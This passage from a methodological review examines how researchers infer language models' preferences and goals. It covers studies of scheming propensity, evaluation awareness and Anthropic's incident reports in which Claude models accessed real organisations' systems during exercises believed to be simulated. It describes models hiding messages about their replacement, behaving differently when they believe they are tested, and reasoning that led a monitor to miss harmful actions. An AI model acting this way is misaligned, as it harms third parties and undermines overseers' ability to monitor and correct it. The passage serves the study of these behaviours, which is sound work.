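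*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices in the 5% of pairs that were held out. Like Brown and Young's test on held-out pairs of objects, this is a mild test, because the outcomes also appeared in other pairs. Some pairs were also easy to predict, because three of the four kinds of outcome were numbers of people or animals saved, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for political policies, which had no such numbers.

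Mazeika and colleagues also made harder predictions. If a model has stable utilities, the utility of a gamble should be the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. They measured the utility of the gambles separately and found that it came closer to this average in larger models. This is better evidence than predicting choices on another random set of pairs, because it uses the utilities of the prizes to predict the utility of a new kind of option.

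*Incoherent Values?* (2026) instead varied statements by degree and checked whether preferences moved steadily in one direction. It found current models much less coherent than earlier work had suggested. The variations were qualitative, which may explain why models responded to them less coherently than to numbers of lives. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) also went beyond simple choices to test whether valuations were consistent. If a model values one item at $50 and another at $30, it should also name $20 as the fair payment for exchanging them. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the judgements. But the judgements were about what a person would want, so they could be inconsistent even if the model's own preferences were not.

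### Menus that should make no difference

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested whether models' choices depend on irrelevant features of a menu. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They gave every model the same menus, built from a fixed grid of 170 portfolios. Besides varying the returns and risks, they swapped the labels A and B, offered two identical portfolios, and added a third portfolio that was worse than both others.

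The models passed the tests that concerned the portfolios themselves. All 12 favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it almost always preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score on this test, 0.857, and four models had perfect scores.

The models did much worse when the changes should have made no difference. When offered two identical portfolios, nine of the models put, on average, more than 95% of their probability on one label. This costs an investor nothing, since the portfolios are the same, but it shows that a label can affect the answer. Researchers who present each pair in both orders and average the results, as Mazeika and colleagues did, will record such a model as indifferent.

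The third portfolio tested a stricter form of independence of irrelevant alternatives than the restaurant example. Buchanan and Foster require the odds of choosing one good portfolio over the other, and not only the choice itself, to stay the same when a bad one is added. If the odds change by a factor of *k*, the score is 2/(1 + *k*). The models' average scores ranged from 0.920 down to 0.122, and the lowest corresponds to a change of about 15-fold, which could turn even odds into 15 to 1. A strong favourite might still remain the favourite, so Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

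They also fitted a measure of risk aversion, β, using the formula

*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. Every model was averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Take a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. At the lower value of β, the formula favours the riskier portfolio (7.0 against 5.6). At the higher value, it favours the safer one (4.5 against −1.0).

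For the open models, Buchanan and Foster's formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in strength of preference, but they measured this on the same menus they had used to fit it. They warn that a risk attitude measured on portfolios may not describe behaviour elsewhere. They also trained a small model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched that target. Researchers could use models like this to check whether a method of inferring goals finds the right goal, just as they use experts with known rewards in inverse reinforcement learning.

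### From choosing an outcome to working for it

A goal should also help predict behaviour other than choices between two labelled options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, this would be far better than guessing, but the utilities still fail to predict many of the answers.

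Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to a model's choices and then tested them on a more distant kind of behaviour, whether the model would work harder for the outcomes it preferred. The model had to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two prompts in a pair differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then compared the two pieces of writing without being shown the outcomes.

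Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 comparisons, and more than half were ties. In the rest, the writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. They also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

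| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | Reliable effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | none |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | better in 25 of 28 combinations |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" at the task | 61.2% | better in 10 of 28 combinations |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | worse overall |

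The appeal to effort shows that the models were not already doing their best. Larger differences in utility did not reliably help either, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman also report no reliable effect in further checks on mathematics, programming and other tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by choices do not act as incentives. This follows if the models believed that better writing would bring about the promised outcome. But they may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and then they could prefer an outcome without seeing any reason to work harder for it. The harmful outcomes did affect the writing, so the models were not just ignoring the sponsor's promises. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and a trained aversion to the words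 could have the same effect without any belief in the sponsor. They also did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost. The experiment is still evidence against using a measured preference ranking on its own to predict how hard a model will work.

### The same question inside another task

Trhlik and colleagues kept the choice of outcomes the same but varied the task, comparing the bare question with four writing tasks, from a news article to a video script. They named the task in a line at the top of each prompt and told the model to reason within it in another line after the two options. They picked the tasks to differ in formality, audience and point of view, and wrote these lines before collecting the answers.

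In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, from better "vibes" to higher life expectancy. They tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of contexts, and found a significant difference in 37% of the tests. With Llama-3.3-70B, they also tested the effect of smaller changes. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, rewording the prompt in 3 of 30, and changing the randomness of the model's output in 8 of 150. The last figure is about what chance would produce, since these tests give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

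Another experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes separately in each context. The broad order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts, though outcomes still shifted by about 2.5 places on average. Outcomes involving animals and human lives moved more than world events such as nuclear war. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two regions when it was a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

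Exchange rates were even less stable. Mazeika and colleagues had used utilities to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, and estimated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio was 2.47 times the lowest, though estimation error alone would create some gap between them. Ratios from two contexts typically differed by a smaller factor of 1.55.

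The bare question is itself a context that can influence the preferences a model shows. All five models ranked richer countries higher under the bare question than they did on average across contexts. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit post differed more from the other contexts. The bare question also led the models to write in a formal, heavily hedged style, much like a school essay. An index rule therefore has to treat it as one context among others, since a ranking measured there predicts rankings in news articles no more reliably than one measured in school essays.

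In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) made larger changes to the question. They asked models 23 general questions of principle, then asked about concrete scenarios. For example, they asked whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a self-driving car should swerve into one person, or two, to spare five others. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

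Gu and colleagues explain these changes by suggesting that the model infers a different guiding principle from each scenario. But they identify the principle from the option the model chose, so the explanation is post hoc indexing even though they wrote the scenarios in advance. Some of the mismatches may not be inconsistent. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and in the matching scenario the model plays Peter, who must choose between two women. A model could consistently answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income.

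### Why the studies disagree about stable preferences

In every study, the researchers chose the contexts and put them in the prompts before the models answered. The studies differ much more in what the researchers used the fitted preferences or beliefs to predict.

| Study | What the researchers measured first | What they compared it with | Kind of context held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | beliefs, with most payoffs stated | other answers about the same case | framings, domains, and both together |
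| Abels and colleagues | preferences in tasks or games | play in other games | games |
| Mazeika and colleagues | utilities from choices | gambles and open answers | the form of the question |
| Zhou and Ackerman | utilities from choices | quality of writing | all the writing tasks |
| Trhlik and colleagues | utilities in each context | utilities in the other contexts | none, as they fitted every context |
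| Buchanan and Foster | risk aversion | choices on the same menus | none in the main estimates |
| Gu and colleagues | stated principles | choices in scenarios | the scenarios |

Some of the disagreement is only about how stable a preference needs to be. A ranking from another context is probably enough to tell whether a model prefers curing a disease to losing money, but it is not enough to tell how many dollars the model would trade for a life. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that the rankings are coherent, while Trhlik and colleagues emphasise the changes within them, and their results are largely compatible.

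Findings on the effect of capability appear to conflict. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models were more consistent across framings. Trhlik and colleagues found that, of the five models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least. The likely reason is that the studies varied different things. Smolin and Wilder's framings, such as a bet at nine to one and an instruction to act at 10%, call for the same decision, so a capable model should treat them alike. Trhlik and colleagues used contexts with different readers, such as a news article and a Reddit post, and a capable model may adapt to those readers. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the contrast suggests that consistency is not a single quality that grows with capability.

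It is also unclear whose preferences a model expresses when it writes for someone else. A model that favours one outcome in a news article and another in a video script may have different goals in the two contexts. Or it may have the single goal of writing what the user wants, but different beliefs about what news editors and video makers want. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. Telling the model what the user thinks would help to answer it. If the differences between contexts then disappeared, the second explanation would be more plausible.

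They have released all 1.2 million choices, so their data would also allow a stricter test of a context-indexed model. A researcher could write an index rule in terms of formality, audience and point of view, fit it to four of the contexts, and predict the choices in the fifth. She should compare its predictions with those from the average ranking in the other four, which might do well because the rankings are so similar. Even if the rule predicted better whichever context was held out, five contexts would be a small sample. Under the formula that Andrews and colleagues used for economic models, fitting to four contexts at a time guarantees only a 1/6 probability that the error in a sixth context will be no larger than the largest error in the tests, even when all six contexts come from the same population.

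## Contexts set by the experimenter and contexts as the model sees them

People want goal models of AI systems partly to foresee misconduct, but research on misconduct has often been less careful about contexts than the studies of preferences and beliefs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They criticized many of the studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. They also found little theory of what would count as scheming, and too much talk of what models want and understand.

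They compare this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to sign. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people were impressed. But nobody had worked out how often an animal that signed all day would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the signs they hoped to see.

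Without the right control, it can be unclear which context variable affects a model's behaviour. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then tell it to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on, they may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its behaviour is just as inconsistent, the contradiction matters, not the threat of shutdown. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess that counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent. Counting them this way is post hoc indexing, because the only evidence of such an attempt was the unexpected move itself, which may just have been a bad move.

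### Twelve factors, varied independently

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to do better. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that also employed Summerfield and his co-authors. They registered their questions and analysis in advance and built 11 environments in which a model could show "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning action on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommends getting rid of the assistant, or a spam filter could misfile a security alert about AI.

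They then chose 12 factors that might affect this behaviour. They call six of them strategic because these should matter to an agent working out how to achieve its goals, though they admit the division is a judgement call.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| whether the prompt gives the model a goal | instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | instructions to act independently or to consult people |
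| whether it faces replacement or restriction | instructions about how to reason |
| whether people will review its actions | the amount of irrelevant material |
| whether the unsanctioned action would work | the date |
| whether its reasoning is private | the label on its reasoning section |

For each run, the team drew a value for each of the 12 factors at random, independently of the others. This avoids the correlations that complicated Grietzer's analysis of the mazes. The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models. Since the team set every factor before the model acted, all 12 are ex ante context variables on any reading of "independently".

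The analysis uses logistic regression with Grietzer's formula. The sum in the exponent now contains one number for the value of each factor, plus a baseline, *b*, for one model in one environment. Adding to the sum multiplies the odds of misconduct. Adding 0.69 doubles them, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to about 50%, or 96% to about 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

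Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs (odds of 1 to 19), and a goal conflict and an instruction to act independently each double the odds. With both present, the odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. The formula assumes that a goal conflict has the same effect on the odds with or without the instruction. It would therefore fit badly if a model misbehaved only when it was both under threat and unobserved, as a theory of scheming might suggest.

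The team also had a reason to study changes in behaviour, not just its frequency. If one model interferes with its shutdown less often than others, it may care less about its own survival, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. The rate fits both explanations, but researchers can tell them apart by varying whether interfering would save the model.

### Circular analysis

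The models usually did nothing wrong in the first versions of the environments, so the team altered the environments until some misconduct appeared, as researchers in this field often do. This practice risks what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. For example, a researcher writes a scenario in which a model is under threat, adjusts it until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misconduct becomes rarer, and she concludes that the model was protecting itself.

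The rate of misbehavior may fall when a threat is removed from a scenario even if the threat had no effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not it is under threat. A researcher writes 20 versions of the scenario, all with a threat, and runs each version 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more cases of misbehavior, a rate of 15% or higher. If she picks that version and runs it again without the threat, the rate will probably drop back towards 5%.

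Running the chosen version again with the threat would expose this mistake but miss a subtler one. Language models respond to accidental details of wording, and the chosen version may really cause more misconduct because of how its details happen to combine. Removing almost any of them might then lower the rate, so a drop after she removed the threat would not show that the threat had a special role.

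Järviniemi and colleagues tested their alterations on random combinations of the 12 factors, so they could favour changes that raised the average rate of misconduct across runs with and without a threat. They also picked the models for these trials at random, to avoid tuning the environments to one model. For each environment, they told the language models judging the runs which specific act to look for, such as hiding a certain message, so the judges, unlike the chess researchers, did not have to guess at a motive.

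The team departed from the registered plan in three ways. It dropped three models because they were expensive and changed two details of the calculations, with little or no effect on the results. The plan is public, so readers can check this.

### What the factors predicted

To compare the two groups of factors, let *A* be the improvement in fit from adding only the strategic factors to the baselines, *B* the improvement from adding only the non-strategic ones, and *C* the improvement from adding all 12. The strategic share is

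(*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*

This averages the strategic factors' contribution when added first (*A*) and when added last (*C* − *B*), as a fraction of the total. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the share is 55%. Among the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement, and the share was between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

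Järviniemi and colleagues say they are unsure what to infer from these figures. One reason for caution is that the share depends on how forcefully the prompts expressed each factor. Goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, while whether an action would work could depend on a single calendar entry.

The directions of the effects are easier to interpret. The team fitted the formula separately to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment, and looked at the cases where a factor made a significant difference. Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's goals, increased misconduct as expected in 92% of these cases. The effects of threats and the privacy of reasoning were less consistent, and those of oversight and efficacy (whether the action would work) were less consistent still and less often large.

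The weak result for efficacy matters for goal attribution because an agent that hides a message to keep its job has no reason to hide it if the chief executive will hear the news anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But they say that their hints about efficacy tended to be subtle, and they do not know whether the models drew the intended conclusion.

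A factor can also predict an action well but leave the goal unclear. More capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflicts, and the effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models. Much of this effect came from one environment, in which a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification instead when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because time was short. A model might do this to obstruct the user, or because checking is sensible when colleagues disagree.

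### What the study leaves untested

The fitted formula cannot predict how often a model will misbehave in a new environment. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of its runs in one environment and in none of its 1,448 runs in another. The formula puts such differences into the baseline *b*, which researchers can learn only by watching the model in each environment. Even someone who trusted the study completely could predict only that a goal conflict would probably raise the odds of misconduct in a new environment, not whether those odds would start at one in ten or one in a million.

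The 11 environments are also variations on only six scenarios. The team has released its transcripts, so other researchers could estimate the effects from five scenarios and use them to predict the results in the sixth. This would be a stricter test than checking the direction of the effects.

It is less clear that the results apply to ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that they tuned the environments to produce misconduct, which makes them unlike typical situations and may encourage models to play a role. Much of the misconduct was mild or debatable, so the results may not carry over to worse acts. The models also sometimes wrote that they were being tested.

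This last problem affects the factors themselves. In the Claude 4.5 models, adding a goal conflict or a threat changed the odds of such remarks by up to a factor of two. A goal conflict might therefore affect behaviour partly by making the scene look staged. The model would then be responding to a different context from the one the experimenter set.

### "It thought this was a test"

An observer can easily explain any behavior by assuming a context that exists only in the model's view. If she says that the model thought the situation was a test, she can explain misbehavior by adding that it thought no one would get hurt, and good behavior by adding that it wanted to pass.

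Both patterns seem to occur. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that aim to pass when they detect a test, and others that comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when the prompt said that safety researchers would review its response. The same prompt made qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. An index rule based on perceived testing must therefore specify in advance how to tell whether a model thinks it is being tested, and in which direction its behaviour will change if it does.

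Some evidence for such perceptions is weaker than it sounds. When researchers show models a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation, the models answer correctly more often than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that this does not show that a model recognizes when it is being evaluated itself. Similarly, a network can classify photographs as indoor or outdoor without detecting whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

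### The simulation that was real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described exercises in which Claude models were set against made-up companies. The models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic explained this mainly by the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on their own statements. It now blames biased reasoning and a reckless determination to finish the task.

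The July explanation was only partly post hoc, because the models had often called their surroundings simulated before they acted. But the belief used to explain their behavior changed from case to case. Claude Mythos 5 carried on after writing that the systems were simulated, and an internal research model stopped after eventually writing that a company was real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a company was real but carried on, which a belief in simulation cannot explain. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.7 had assumed the real company was part of the exercise. This changed the relevant context from whether the model thought the target was real to whether it thought it had permission.

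A patch of this kind may still be right, as the prediction of Neptune was, and we can find out by testing it on something new. In September, Anthropic's researchers edited the models' inputs and reran the models from points in the original transcripts.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | nothing | engaged with the real company's system in 69% |
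| Opus 4.7 | added a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | added a firmer prohibition in a message to the model | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | nothing | went ahead with its plan in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | added signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | stated outright that the system was on the public internet | 0%, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
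| Research model | nothing | stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | 0% |
| Research model | began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |

The researchers' results matched the permission account of Opus 4.7, which predicts that signs the company was real will make little difference and signs that access was forbidden will make a large one.

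The simulation account of Mythos 5 did worse. Adding signs of reality at the point where the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The outright statement did deter it, so a defender of the account could say that Mythos 5 stops only when it is certain. That may be true, but this defense adds a threshold of certainty after the results are known. To test it, researchers would have to choose the threshold first and then try signs of intermediate strength.

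The research model's decision to stop was the kind of anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues warn about. In July, Anthropic had noted that the decision was consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that the number of cases was small. In the reruns, the model stopped within ten actions only about one time in 18.

### What the model wrote before acting

One way to determine the perceived context independently of the model's action is to use the model's written reasoning. A reader sees the transcript only up to the point of action, records whether the model has called the situation a test, and predicts what it will do. Seeing the action could influence how she reads an ambiguous remark. Anthropic's researchers say that, in practice, they trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because they have more experience interpreting them.

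This method's weakness is that the reasoning may justify a course the model is already set on. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from Mythos 5's incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. The research model showed a smaller gap, with 66% judged real in isolation and 31% at the time.

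Someone who relies on the written reasoning can end up with the same bias. An automated monitor that read both Mythos 5's reasoning and its actions flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic's researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Models can also recognise a test and not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the Institute's researchers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The reasoning that outsiders can read may also be only a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study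 of whether models' own values bias their answers, found more signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in the summaries.

One problem with asking the model directly is that the question becomes part of the context. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note. Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one isn't necessarily a lie.

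### Measurements of the model's internal state

A measurement of the model's activations does not depend on what the model writes. The usual tool is a linear probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) builds one from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction. Researchers can calculate the score before the model writes anything.

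Heidari and colleagues tested six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe scored the benchmark question as more test-like than the ordinary request in over 70% of pairs. At some layers it did worse than guessing, so an observer who picks the layer after seeing the results has some of the freedom that the robot's owner had when she tried forty quantities.

The probe's scores were also poor predictors of what the models would write. Across prompts, the correlation between the score and statements about being tested never exceeded 0.19 in any model at any layer. One reason may be that at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such statements. Yet shifting the activations in the test-like direction made the statements more common in several models. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts what the model writes when the activations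 are left unchanged.

A probe may also be measuring something other than evaluation awareness. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. She then rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these requests as evaluations, but none of the test questions phrased conversationally, so it had learned to detect the format.

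Devbunova largely fixed this by training another probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test questions. But she tested it on a random 20% of the prompts from the same four sets, so a probe that had learned some other peculiarity of each set would also pass. A new set from a different source would be a better check, just as a new school was a better check on the cleaning robot than new visits to the same school.

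The deeper difficulty is that researchers rarely know the right answer against which to check what they decode from a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes a map from the activations of an agent crossing a grid, and that map can be checked against the grid itself. Researchers have nothing comparable for checking whether a model takes a particular prompt to be a test.

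Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one. They trained a model on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a special symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning and to keep using the symbol. This gave them a label for every answer. They tested ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool, and none could reliably recover the labels from the activations.

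The label also has gaps. When the prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a standard test of general knowledge. But in one test of models acting as agents, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Some of the tools' errors may therefore be errors in the label. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to use an internal measurement to decide what a model believed when other evidence is unclear.

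Anthropic's own measurements of Mythos 5 were similarly inconclusive. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's activations into ordinary language. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

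### Deliberate changes to the cues

Researchers can instead change what the model sees and watch what it does, as Anthropic's researchers did in the reruns. Because they put the cue there themselves, they don't need to infer it from the behaviour. Smith and colleagues recommend such comparisons for telling a reflex from a plan. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned the habit.

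The weakness here is that the model may not interpret a cue as the experimenter intended. If a hint that an action will fail makes no difference, as often happened in Järviniemi and colleagues' study, the model's choice may not depend on the consequences it expects, or the model may not have inferred that the action would fail. Checking what the model inferred can help, but the check has to rely on the model's statements or activations, so it has the same problems as those methods.

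A cue can also change a model's behaviour without changing its belief about whether it is being tested. *Value Leakage* added a note to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, and this greatly reduced bias in almost all the models. The paper argues that hidden awareness of testing was therefore unlikely to have caused the bias, because the note could not have made an already aware model more aware. This assumes that awareness is all or nothing, but the note could have made a slightly suspicious model more suspicious. It might also have worked as an instruction to be careful, whatever the model believed about being tested.

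The position of a cue matters too. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the scope of its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. They suspect that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue. Reruns from the middle of a transcript include such actions, so they may not show what the model would do from a fresh start.

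For some purposes, an observer can leave beliefs out. "Opus 4.7 mostly keeps away from a system that displays a notice forbidding access" is a usable index rule, and anyone can apply it by looking for the notice. But the rule doesn't cover a prohibition in an old email or a contract. An observer would bring in a belief about permission because it might connect all these cues. A researcher could test this with the approach Smolin and Wilder used for beliefs about patients. The researcher would estimate from some cues how strongly a model believes it has permission, then use the estimate to predict its response to other kinds of cues.

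A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested also make its behavior harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers built a simulated exercise resembling the incidents and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These results cannot show whether they would have held back on a real network or convinced themselves that it was a simulation too. More realistic exercises would help, but researchers also need records of ordinary use, where they have not set the cues and must infer the context from what the model saw.
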